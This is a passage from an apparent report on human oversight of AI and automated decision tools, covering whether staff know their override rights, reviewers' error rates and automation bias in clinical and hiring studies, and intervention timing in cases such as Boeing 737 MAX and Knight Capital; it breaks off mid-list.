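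Sixty percent of respondents said they understood AI's limitations, such as bias, invented facts and lack of transparency. Yet 64% had received no formal AI training, and 66% said their organisation had no clear guidelines for using AI in HR. Since 60% and 66% add up to 126%, at least 26% of respondents must have said both that they understood the limitations and that they had no clear guidelines. These people may well suspect that a candidate's score is wrong but have no clear guidance on what to do about it.

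CIPD describes the situation as "awareness without agency". The missing guidelines are consistent with a lack of agency, but the evidence for awareness is weaker because respondents rated their own understanding. Someone who has read that AI can be biased may sincerely say they understand this without knowing which candidates a particular tool underrates. The survey did not ask whether respondents could override the tools they used.

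Some staff would have found it odd to be asked whether they knew they had a right to intervene. In 43% of HR departments, individuals were experimenting with AI informally, without structure or policy. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to summarise a CV can ignore the summary without anyone's permission. But if her employer does not know she is using the chatbot, it cannot have told her when the summaries tend to mislead or whom to inform when they do.

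Even so, 61% of respondents thought HR professionals like themselves should be personally responsible if AI contributes to a wrong decision, and 71% said their organisation had not clearly defined accountability for such errors. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 32% gave both answers. If Sterz and colleagues are right about moral responsibility, respondents who don't know enough to intervene are accepting more blame than they deserve.

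### Police officers and judges in the Basque Country

Surveys of this kind ask about AI in general, but a user's rights depend on the system and the job. A police tool in the Basque Country, in northern Spain, shows how specific the relevant knowledge can be. The regional police, the Ertzaintza, use a questionnaire called EPV-R to estimate the risk that a person will commit severe violence against a partner. Like the Polish profiling tool, it is not AI in the present sense. It has 20 questions, each with a fixed number of points, and a maximum score of 48. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, a score above 10 means medium risk, above 18 high and above 24 severe. The police use the result to decide how much protection the victim receives and also send it to the judge.

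Oskar Fernandez, a chief inspector who developed the platform the police use to manage these cases, told AlgorithmWatch that officers can raise the tool's risk level but never lower it, presumably because a level that is too low may leave a victim unprotected. An officer who had learned only that "officers can change the result" would wrongly think she could lower a level that seemed too high. Fernandez could not say how often officers had used their right to change the level, because the police do not actively record it.

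Calvo Marugay's master's thesis (2020), *Límites de las herramientas de valoración de riesgo en contextos policiales*, describes the risk tools that police use as purely statistical, with no room for officers to apply their own judgement or add other factors. This conflicts with Fernandez's account. The rule or the practice may have changed between the two accounts, or the right to raise the risk level may belong to specialists and not to the officer who fills in the questionnaire. Officers may also have had the right, but so few knew of it that a researcher who studied the tool with its users missed it. Neither source settles the matter, and a new officer who consulted both would not know what she was allowed to do.

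For the thesis, Calvo Marugay brought together eight officers at the Bilbao police station who regularly assessed victims' risk with EPV-R. He asked them to write down the tool's limitations, merged their 50 suggestions into 19 through discussion, and had each officer rank the five most important. Difficulty getting reports and medical histories from courts and forensic units came first by a wide margin, with 29 of the 120 available points. The officers also complained that some questions were vague and that the tool left out economic violence, which they considered an important risk factor.

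Calvo Marugay concluded that the officers knew the tool perfectly, but he inferred this from a discussion of its limitations and did not test it. They clearly knew its weak points, which would help them judge when a low score might be misleading. He did not report asking whether they could change a result, on what grounds or how. The officers were unusually well prepared, with specialist training in gender-based violence and an average of almost seven years in the field. He acknowledged that such a small group does not represent the Ertzaintza.

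The judges who receive the scores, by contrast, do not have to follow the tool. Julián García, who was an examining judge in the region for 14 years, did not always do so. He told AlgorithmWatch about a woman whose partner watched her home from a bench and rang her doorbell at night. The tool rated the risk as low, but García considered it high and granted a protection order. He therefore knew that he could disagree and how to act on it, but he received the score with little context on how the tool had produced it.

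García said that the tool gives great weight to weapons and signs of physical violence, so its result is less reliable where nobody has documented these. A judge who knew this would have a rule for when to distrust a low score. The rule would fit in two lines beside the score, short enough to be read even by the judges who have to decide within an hour.

García is one judge, and the tool's defenders have objected to generalising from his experience. *Misconceptions about intimate partner violence risk assessment algorithm in the Basque Country* (2025) replies to an academic critique of the tool that drew on a single professional's account. It also objects that the critique calculated error rates from a pilot version instead of the version in use, and that it assumed judges' opinions are better than the tool's assessments when accumulated research points the other way. If that research is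 right, encouraging judges to disagree with the tool more often could make decisions worse. But the reply also suggests improving the risk reports and training judicial professionals, so both sides accept that judges could be better informed about the tool.

### Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County

Staff who have used a single tool for a long time can learn a lot about when to disregard it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of possible child maltreatment and recommend whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have used a predictive model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It estimates how likely it is that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years because of serious safety problems (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). State law lets the county decide whether to investigate or dismiss the category of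 reports for which staff use the tool.

The model gives each report a score from 1 to 20, and what staff may do with it depends on their role. A call screener can disagree with the score in her recommendation, but a supervisor makes the final decision. If the score is 18 or more, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor who wants to dismiss the report must use a separate override process. A call screener who has never needed that process might reasonably think that a report with a score of 19 has to be investigated.

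Outside researchers spent about 37.5 hours in the screening office with nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched staff make 21 recommendations or decisions with the tool, asked them to think aloud, and interviewed them afterwards. Staff regularly compared the score with information the model did not have. For example, repeated reports about a family can raise its score, but staff considered whether separated parents might be reporting each other as part of a dispute. One call screener discounted a parent's criminal history because the parent had kept a clean record for ten years and seemed to have started a new life. Staff also disregarded risk factors that belonged to a parent who had no contact with the child.

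The call screeners also took into account that the model estimates whether a court will remove the child within two years, while they have to decide whether a report calls for an investigation. A high score can be a sound forecast but a poor reason to investigate a trivial complaint. Staff who understand this difference have a general rule for when to depart from the score, which is more useful than a warning that AI sometimes makes mistakes.

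*Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) cites research by De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that front-line workers sought a supervisor's approval to override a score they considered wrong, so these workers evidently knew whom to ask.

These workers seem much better informed than the survey results suggest, probably because of who they are. Four of the nine call screeners and all four supervisors had been in their jobs for at least five years. They worked with one tool, in one office, on a task they could also do without it. Taking part was voluntary, so the most interested staff may have come forward. A new employee who uses several AI products has not had the same chance to learn how any of them fails.

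### How the knowledge reaches users, and where it gets lost

In a well-run organisation, the supplier explains the system's limits and controls, the organisation turns this into an internal policy, and new staff learn the policy during induction and learn the rest on the job. Information can be lost at any of these stages.

If the supplier leaves something out, the later stages can rarely restore it. EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software (automation, but not AI) could push the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. Boeing assumed that the software would handle routine adjustments and pilots would handle situations that needed judgement. But the system was not transparent and pilots were inadequately trained, so they hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Pilots know that they may take control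 of an aircraft, but these pilots did not know what the software was doing or how to counter it.

Information can also fail to reach staff through the organisation's own policy. A quarter of ISACA's respondents said their organisation had no active AI policy, and another 30% had only a limited one. Existing policies can also become outdated. PwC found that many organisations review their human-in-the-loop controls quarterly or less often, while the systems, their data and their uses keep changing. For example, a policy might tell recruiters to raise the scores of applicants with foreign degrees because the system scores them too low. If the supplier then fixes the fault, recruiters who still follow the policy will give those applicants an unfair advantage.

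Staff should learn the policy through induction and training, where the EU's AI literacy duty applies. But in the CIPD survey, only 15% of HR professionals reported mandatory, structured programmes, while 35% relied entirely on teaching themselves. Experimenting with a tool can show users what it does, but not what their employer permits.

Information also gets lost when an output is passed to people who haven't had the training. The Basque officers who fill in the questionnaire have specialist training, but the judges who read the result work for another institution, and at least one of them received a score with almost no explanation. The same could happen when a hospital forwards an AI-generated risk score to a family doctor, or when a recruitment agency sends an employer a ranked list. The recipient may have full authority to disregard the result but not know how reliable it is.

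Staff also learn from one another. The Allegheny workers tried to make sense of the model with colleagues, and this seems to have served them reasonably well. But colleagues also pass on local habits. In a Polish job centre where the manager had forbidden changes to profiles, a new counsellor would soon have learned not to make them, and would effectively not have known that the ministry's rules gave her the right to.

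### Skills that fade without use

Staff may also lose what they once knew. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control rather than AI, describes how operators who only monitor an automated plant gradually lose the skill of running it by hand. Yet they have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

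The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* applies similar reasoning to office work. It uses the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts to raise the question of when she would lose her ability to notice what a draft leaves out. She would still know that she may reject a clause and how to do it, but she would be less able to judge which clauses to reject. An annual reminder of the override policy would not restore that judgment.

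The article calls for a "demonstrated ability to override the system" and for regular practice without it, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Both proposals make sense, but the article offers no measurements of lawyers or other office workers losing these skills. It mentions that the AI company Anthropic found AI use concentrated in mid-to-high-wage knowledge work but declined to predict that people would lose skills as a result. The risk of losing skills also depends on how the work is organised. Allegheny's call screeners still take the calls and read the case histories themselves, so they keep practising most of the judgement they need to question a score.

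How often staff should refresh their training is equally uncertain. Calvo Marugay cites British health-service guidance that recommends training at least every three years for people who assess the risk of violence. That interval may suit a questionnaire that stays the same for a decade, but it is long for people using software that the supplier changes several times a year.

### What nobody in these studies asked

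None of these surveys or interviews directly tested whether day-to-day users know their override rights. Researchers would need to ask users whether they may reject their system's output, on what grounds and by what steps, then compare the answers with the organisation's rules. Someone may have done this in a particular profession, but the evidence here comes from studies of related questions and includes no survey of nurses, benefits clerks or bank staff.

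| Who took part | What the researchers recorded | Kind of knowledge it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400+ audit, governance and security specialists | Whether they knew of a documented process, and how long a halt would take | That a procedure exists, and in part how to use it |
| IT leaders | Confidence in their own ability to override and in the workforce's grasp of AI's limits | How to override (leaders) and when (workforce) |
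| 327 HR professionals | Self-rated understanding of AI's limits | When to intervene |
| 8 Basque police officers | Limitations of the tool that they listed and ranked | When to intervene |
| 13 Allegheny call screeners and supervisors | Observed decisions and interviews | When to intervene, and in part how |

The evidence on training has a similar gap. ISACA counted organisations that train all their employees and CIPD reported how many people had received training, but neither compared types of training or checked whether trained staff intervened more appropriately. PwC suggests a clear link between investing in people and putting oversight into practice, and mentions AI coaches and pairing technologists with experts in the business, but it publishes no comparison with organisations that do neither. These figures give an employer no basis for choosing between a general AI course, a one-page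 notice of the right to override and an hour of practice with the controls.

The notice is the cheapest of the three and might be enough for staff who already understand the system well, like the Allegheny call screeners. HR professionals who have neither training nor guidelines would learn from it only whether they may intervene. The earlier worked example used an invented figure of 80% for how often users know of their right. To get a real figure, an organisation would have to ask its own staff.

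## Recognising the case that calls for an override

A user who knows the rules still has to notice when an output is wrong, and a wrong score usually looks just like a right one. A hiring manager who knows to look for experience the tool did not count must still read the application closely enough to find it. According to Gaube and colleagues, catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work.

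### Reviewers as detectors

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output or by overriding a correct one. Her hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, and her false-override rate is the share of correct outputs that she overrides.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system produces 10,000 outputs and 400 of them are wrong. An eager reviewer overrides 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. A cautious reviewer, who wants stronger evidence before overriding, overrides 40% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the correct ones. Assume that overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a correct one always makes it wrong.

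| | Errors corrected | Errors missed | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Eager reviewer | 240 | 160 | 480 | 640 |
| Cautious reviewer | 160 | 240 | 96 | 336 |

The eager reviewer leaves more wrong decisions than if nobody had reviewed the outputs. Compared with her cautious colleague, she corrects 80 more errors but overturns 384 more correct outputs. The cautious reviewer is better if both mistakes are equally harmful, but they may not be. The eager reviewer is the better choice if missing an error does more than 4.8 times as much harm as overturning a correct output (384 ÷ 80). That may well be true in cancer screening, where a missed tumour can be fatal and a false alarm leads to another scan.

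More generally, let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the hit rate and f the false-override rate. M is the harm from leaving a wrong output in place, and F the harm from overturning a correct one. Review does more good than harm if

h ÷ f > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (F ÷ M)

In the example, (1 − p) ÷ p is 24. The eager reviewer's h ÷ f is 12 and the cautious reviewer's is 40, so only the cautious reviewer passes the test if the harms are equal.

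The two reviewers may be almost equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Signal detection theory measures this ability as d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The eager reviewer scores 1.9 and the cautious one 2.1. They differ mainly in their threshold, the amount of evidence they need before they override. An employer who tells staff to "override more" lowers their threshold, so they catch more errors but also overturn more correct outputs. To catch more errors without overturning more correct outputs, staff need better information, more skill or more time.

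### Why rare errors are harder

If the supplier improves the system so that only 40 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, the eager reviewer corrects 24 errors and overturns 498 correct outputs. Even the cautious reviewer corrects 16 errors and overturns about 100 correct outputs. Both are as skilled as before, but they now introduce far more errors than they remove. They could raise their thresholds for overriding, but then they would miss more of the remaining errors.

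The calculation assumes that the hit rate stays the same as errors become rarer. In practice it may fall, because people find it hard to stay alert when a system has worked flawlessly. They also overlook things they do not expect. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment without AI in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths called nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. A reviewer who checks for one familiar kind of error may miss a new kind in the same way.

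Researchers tend to make rare events common in laboratory studies so that they can measure them in a short time. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), for example, used one mammogram from a woman with cancer for every one from a healthy woman, whereas in ordinary screening almost all the women are healthy. In experiments on wrong AI advice, a third or more of the advice may be wrong. This should make errors easier to notice than they are at work, though participants may also try less hard when no real patient or applicant is involved.

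### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with advice that supposedly came from machine-learning models. The researchers had made a third of this advice wrong. Experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient, and a clinician scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

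Without advice, the clinicians averaged 0.357. Wrong advice lowered this to 0.299, while correct advice raised it only to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance. Across all cases with advice, they averaged 0.356, whereas someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667. They therefore rejected much good advice and were still misled by some of the bad. Their confidence was almost the same whether the advice was right, wrong or absent, so they could not rely on it to tell when they had made a good choice.

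Clinicians who resisted the advice more were not better at spotting errors. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Yet greater familiarity was associated with slightly lower accuracy, though the study cannot show that familiarity caused either result. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn one system's weaknesses, as regular users might.

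Two years later, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong.

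Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. So they departed from about 20% of the correct suggestions, roughly the same as the share of wrong suggestions they corrected. Very experienced radiologists departed from about 18% of the correct suggestions but corrected 45.5% of the wrong ones, so they were much better at telling the two apart. The correction rates may understate how often radiologists rejected wrong suggestions, because a radiologist could reject one and still choose a wrong rating.

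Later work on brain scans found an even larger advantage for experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 cases, with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers became much less likely to rate the scan as unremarkable, while very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

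| Reader's experience | Mammograms: rated correctly despite a wrong suggestion | Brain scans: rated unremarkable without AI | Brain scans: rated unremarkable despite a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings, and the figures cover false alarms but not aneurysms that the AI missed. Still, the very experienced readers show that people can stand by their own judgement when the AI reports a false finding. An employer that assigns review to its most junior staff because the AI makes the work look easy may be choosing the people least able to do it.

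A reviewer might also recognise the right answer and fail to act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists on breast images and scored their classification of the image separately from their plan for the patient. It counted a response as automation bias if either matched the AI's wrong suggestion. An audit of the classifications alone would miss a trainee who read the image correctly but followed the AI's wrong plan.

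The opposite mistake, rejecting useful advice, can be just as hard to correct. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* asked five cardiologists to look for a dangerously narrowed heart valve on ultrasound, with and without AI. Four of them found 77.8% of severe cases without the AI and about 83% with it, and they worked faster with it. The fifth was less accurate without the AI and did not improve with it. The researchers separated out this cardiologist only after seeing the results, so the comparison is exploratory.

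*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes how such resistance can arise. In several forecasting tasks, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even though these could be wrong up to twice as often. A user who catches one memorable error may therefore start rejecting correct outputs too.

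### A heart-sound tool that stopped working

In these experiments, the AI was wrong in scattered cases. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues instead tested whether doctors notice when a system gets steadily worse, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The paper calls all of them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, who work under supervision, and only 11 were experienced doctors.

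The researchers told participants that the AI had achieved 96% accuracy in validation. They then edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were correct, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the recommendation before hearing the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

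Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors there. A person who ignored the AI and guessed would have been right about half the time.

The participants also lowered accuracy while the AI was working well. In the first block, the AI made only one mistake and would have scored 90% alone, but the participants scored 81%. They must have overturned between about 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how many of them caught the AI's mistake.

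In the later blocks, participants did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it. The researchers could measure this because half the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation. The accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly over the 40 recordings, so participants must have abandoned correct answers for wrong advice.

Most participants did not realise that the system was failing, even though they had rejected more than half of its recommendations in the last block. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) said without prompting that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline. A doctor in this position might correct several patients' results without reporting the fault or asking somebody to switch the tool off.

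One possible reason is that the participants blamed themselves. On a five-point scale, their confidence in their answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04 and their trust in the AI from 3.40 to 3.03, but confidence fell sooner. Those who classified first became less confident in their unaided answers even though these were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy may have led doctors to question their own judgement instead of the AI.

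The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, although the steady accuracy of the first answers makes this less likely. The study also cannot separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from that of the mismatched traces. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero within 40 recordings, whereas a real system might fail more slowly or only for some patients, which would be harder to notice.

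Experience made no difference to these results, unlike in the mammogram and brain-scan studies. The study included only 11 experienced doctors, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. These doctors also came from various specialties, and years of practice in anaesthesiology may not help much with heart murmurs. Experience probably helps a reviewer only if it is with the task itself.

Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than treating physicians to find such malfunctions, because they can use monitoring tools to follow results across many patients. Doctors' observations would still be useful. If six doctors in a hospital each reported one odd recommendation, someone who received all six reports might see a pattern that no doctor could see alone.

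### Biased advice in hiring

Some errors cannot be seen in any single case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people in the United States simulated AI advice about job applicants. The participants were members of the public recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, although the trade publication HR Dive calls them "human recruiters". Many had a little experience of hiring or managing staff.

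In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for interview. Two were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's assigned group. These four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check whether participants were paying attention.

Without advice, or with advice that favoured neither group, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose a White majority about 90% of the time, and when it recommended only non-White candidates, they chose a non-White majority about 91% of the time. In other scenarios, the researchers used a milder bias, based on what they had measured in three real language models, and participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations.

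A participant who saw the AI recommend two White candidates had little reason to object, because both were qualified. The bias was visible only in the pattern of recommendations, and each participant saw at most three sets. A hiring manager could review every recommendation carefully and still miss discrimination that a monthly count by ethnic group would reveal.

The experiment may exaggerate how far biased advice would change a real shortlist. Participants had to choose three people from four who were about equally good, so one group always got a majority. Following the advice was an easy way to break the tie and did not mean rejecting a better candidate. If one candidate had been clearly stronger, participants might have resisted more. However, the researchers excluded the 15% of trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, so the results describe people who were paying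 at least some attention.

Thinking the advice was poor did not reliably stop participants from being influenced by it. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated its advice as poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates than when they had no advice. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

Wilson and colleagues also tried an intervention that resembles some workplace bias training. Half the participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and social status before choosing candidates, and the other half took it afterwards. Taking it first seemed to increase the selection of candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Even if the effect is real, the test makes people think about their own bias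 without informing them about the tool's bias.

### Explanations, confidence scores and warnings

If reviewers cannot see why an output is wrong, an explanation of how the system reached it might help. Jacobs and colleagues tested this with their antidepressant advice. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and some with an uninformative one that only mentioned the patient's diagnostic codes. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, or with experts' rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

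| Explanation shown with wrong advice | Average score (0.357 without advice) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.298 |
| Empty explanation | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Experts' rules of thumb | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lower with every type of explanation than they did without advice, but the difference was significant only for the list of facts. The scores for the different explanations did not differ significantly from one another, so the study does not show that rules of thumb are safer than facts. It does show that a short, readable explanation can accompany a bad decision without helping the reader notice it. In one case, the wrong advice was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease due to high blood pressure. An explanation that reminded the clinician of the heart disease would help, but a list of other relevant facts could make the drug look well chosen.

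Later experiments have not shown explanations to be a general remedy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who received systematically biased AI predictions were 61.7% accurate without explanations and 63.9% accurate with them, which was not a significant improvement. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy generally fell when participants saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image influenced the AI.

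Wilson and colleagues cite other studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, and one in which they were more valuable for difficult tasks. The type of explanation seems to matter, so an employer would have to test the explanation its own tool provides.

In the X-ray study, accuracy rose again when participants saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. Because these appeared together and after the heatmap, the result does not show what the percentage contributed. A confidence score can help a reviewer find errors only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. Jacobs and colleagues displayed the predicted likelihood that the patient would stay on the recommended drug, but kept it between 0.70 and 0.80 whether the advice was right or wrong, so it could not help clinicians decide which recommendations to reject.

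An employer's warning about a system may also fail to make staff more careful. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), clinicians followed incorrect advice about chest X-rays even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable. A general warning gives a reviewer a reason to override the system more or less readily, but it does not help her tell which outputs are wrong. If she takes it seriously, she may simply reject more outputs, right or wrong.

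### Judging before seeing the output

Another proposal is to make reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. Barot describes a 2021 experiment in which doctors rated advice that researchers had labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. The quality of the advice affected their diagnoses regardless of the label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed it because they had not yet formed a view, rather than because they deferred to machines. If so, a reviewer who has already committed to an answer should be harder to mislead.

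Schlicker and colleagues also expected this but did not find it. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants who classified first and then saw the recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Each group had only 24 people and the groups' overall accuracy hardly differed, so the result is weak evidence that judging first does harm. It is stronger evidence against relying on judging first as a safeguard, especially since these participants had often written down the right answer just before changing it.

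Reviewers sometimes change their minds for good reasons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists to read mammograms, reassess them after seeing AI output and explain any changes. They changed some ratings because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. An organisation that forbade staff to revise their first answer would prevent useful changes as well as harmful ones.

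Judging first may still be worth the extra time for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues suggest it could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. It also creates a record of what reviewers think before the AI influences them, so a hospital could check whether its doctors abandon correct answers.

### Written criteria for when to override

Gaube and colleagues list "established criteria", professional judgement and the law among the things that can prompt an overseer to intervene. One such criterion might be that a hiring manager checks the score of any applicant who trained abroad. None of the experiments described here tested a written list of such criteria. The closest was the antidepressant study, which gave clinicians experts' rules of thumb on what to consider in choosing a drug, but not on when to distrust the model.

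The detection model suggests why criteria could work. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants in the invented example trained abroad, and that 200 of the 400 errors concern them. If the eager reviewer checks only these applicants, with the same hit rate of 60% and false-override rate of 5%, she corrects 120 errors and overturns 40 correct outputs. Three in four of her overrides are then right, compared with one in three when she checked everybody, and she reads a tenth as many files.

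She has also left the other 200 errors uncorrected, so the criterion works best when a tool's mistakes are concentrated in a known type of case. The provider may know the type from its own testing, or the employer may learn it from past corrections. A criterion written for one known fault will not catch a new one, although some criteria can be general enough to cover faults that nobody has seen before. In the heart-sound study, an instruction to report any recording whose sound and trace did not match would have given participants a reason to question the system, even if they doubted their own ears.

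## Reaching the control and stopping the system in time

A user who decides an output is wrong still has to change it before it does harm. She must find the control, have permission to use it and carry out the steps correctly. If she is stopping the whole system, she must also leave it in a safe state. Then she has to tell everyone who would otherwise act on the old output. A hiring manager who rejects a score may need only a few clicks and an email, but someone supervising a trading system or an aircraft may have only minutes or seconds to act.

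The safe state depends on the system. If a university switches off a grading tool, grading is only delayed. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its pilots must take over from faulty software without losing control. A stopped trading system sends no more orders, but the firm still owns whatever the system bought. The AI Act's stop button is therefore of limited use unless someone has worked out what staff should do after pressing it.

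### The time condition

An intervention prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time before harm

Response time starts at the first sign of the fault, and the time spent acting includes telling other people. The times for each stage add up, so saving ten seconds at any stage has the same effect. A clearer alarm or a control that is easier to reach can therefore make up for a delay elsewhere.

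Staff who are fast enough on average can still often be too late. Suppose, using invented numbers, that harm follows after 60 seconds and staff need 50 seconds on average. If their times follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, they are too late in about 25% of cases. Cutting ten seconds from any stage reduces this to about 9%.

Some harm happens all at once, as in a collision, and intervening afterwards is useless. Other harm builds up for as long as the system runs, so even a late intervention helps, though stopping it sooner reduces the damage further.

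The time reviewers need also depends on what they are asked to decide. EDPS compares confirming that a picture shows a person driving with judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Judging the offence takes longer, so an employer that sets the same quota for both tasks may leave too little time for it. EDPS also gives the example of social media moderators, who have seconds to judge content that an automated system has flagged.

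A person can also notice a problem too late to intervene. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to EDPS, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. They concluded that the distraction impaired her ability to act in time, and that Uber's design did too little to detect or reduce such distraction. Her job was to watch the road and intervene, so it is unlikely that she failed to act because she didn't know she had the right to.

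Designers sometimes expect the system to alert a person when it meets a case it cannot handle. EDPS warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and carry on if nobody has built in a way to hand over control. A handover also takes time. A benefits system can queue a doubtful claim for a caseworker, but the driver of a car at speed has no time to work out what is happening. EDPS therefore recommends safeguards that halt or change the system's actions when it is operating outside the conditions it was built for.

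### Boeing 737 MAX: diagnosing the fault

MCAS, the software that pilots struggled to override in the two 737 MAX crashes, was automation rather than AI. It adjusted the stabiliser, a surface on the aircraft's tail that helps control whether the nose points up or down. The pilots hesitated to override it even though, according to EDPS, its unexpected movements had made them distrust it.

Diagnosis was the step that failed most clearly. A pilot who does not understand why the nose is dropping has to find the cause, or try a remedy without knowing whether it is the right one, while the aircraft descends. Besides the poor transparency and training, EDPS mentions the pilots' reduced awareness of their situation.

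Better knowledge would probably have helped more here than in the other two cases. Crews who understood MCAS and had practised countering it could have diagnosed the problem faster. But EDPS does not state how many seconds the crews had or how many a trained crew would have needed, so its account does not show that training alone would have saved either aircraft. Pilots would also have had to recall the training during the emergency. More predictable software, or a display that made its actions obvious, would have depended less on their memory.

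### Knight Capital: deciding to stop

Staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had much more time, and the harm grew with every minute. The US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to stock exchanges and other trading venues. The SEC describes it as algorithmic and does not call it AI. In late July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code this function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function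 afterward.

On 1 August, a new type of customer order activated the old function on the eighth server. The function kept sending orders to the market because it no longer detected when enough had been bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ultimately lost over $460 million.

The first warning came at about 8:01 that morning, when an internal system began sending a group of staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had about 89 minutes to find the fault before it cost anything. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

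When the market opened, senior staff did notice a large volume of positions, meaning shares that Knight now owned or owed, building up in one account. The tool they used to monitor it made their job harder in several ways:

- it did not generate automatic alerts
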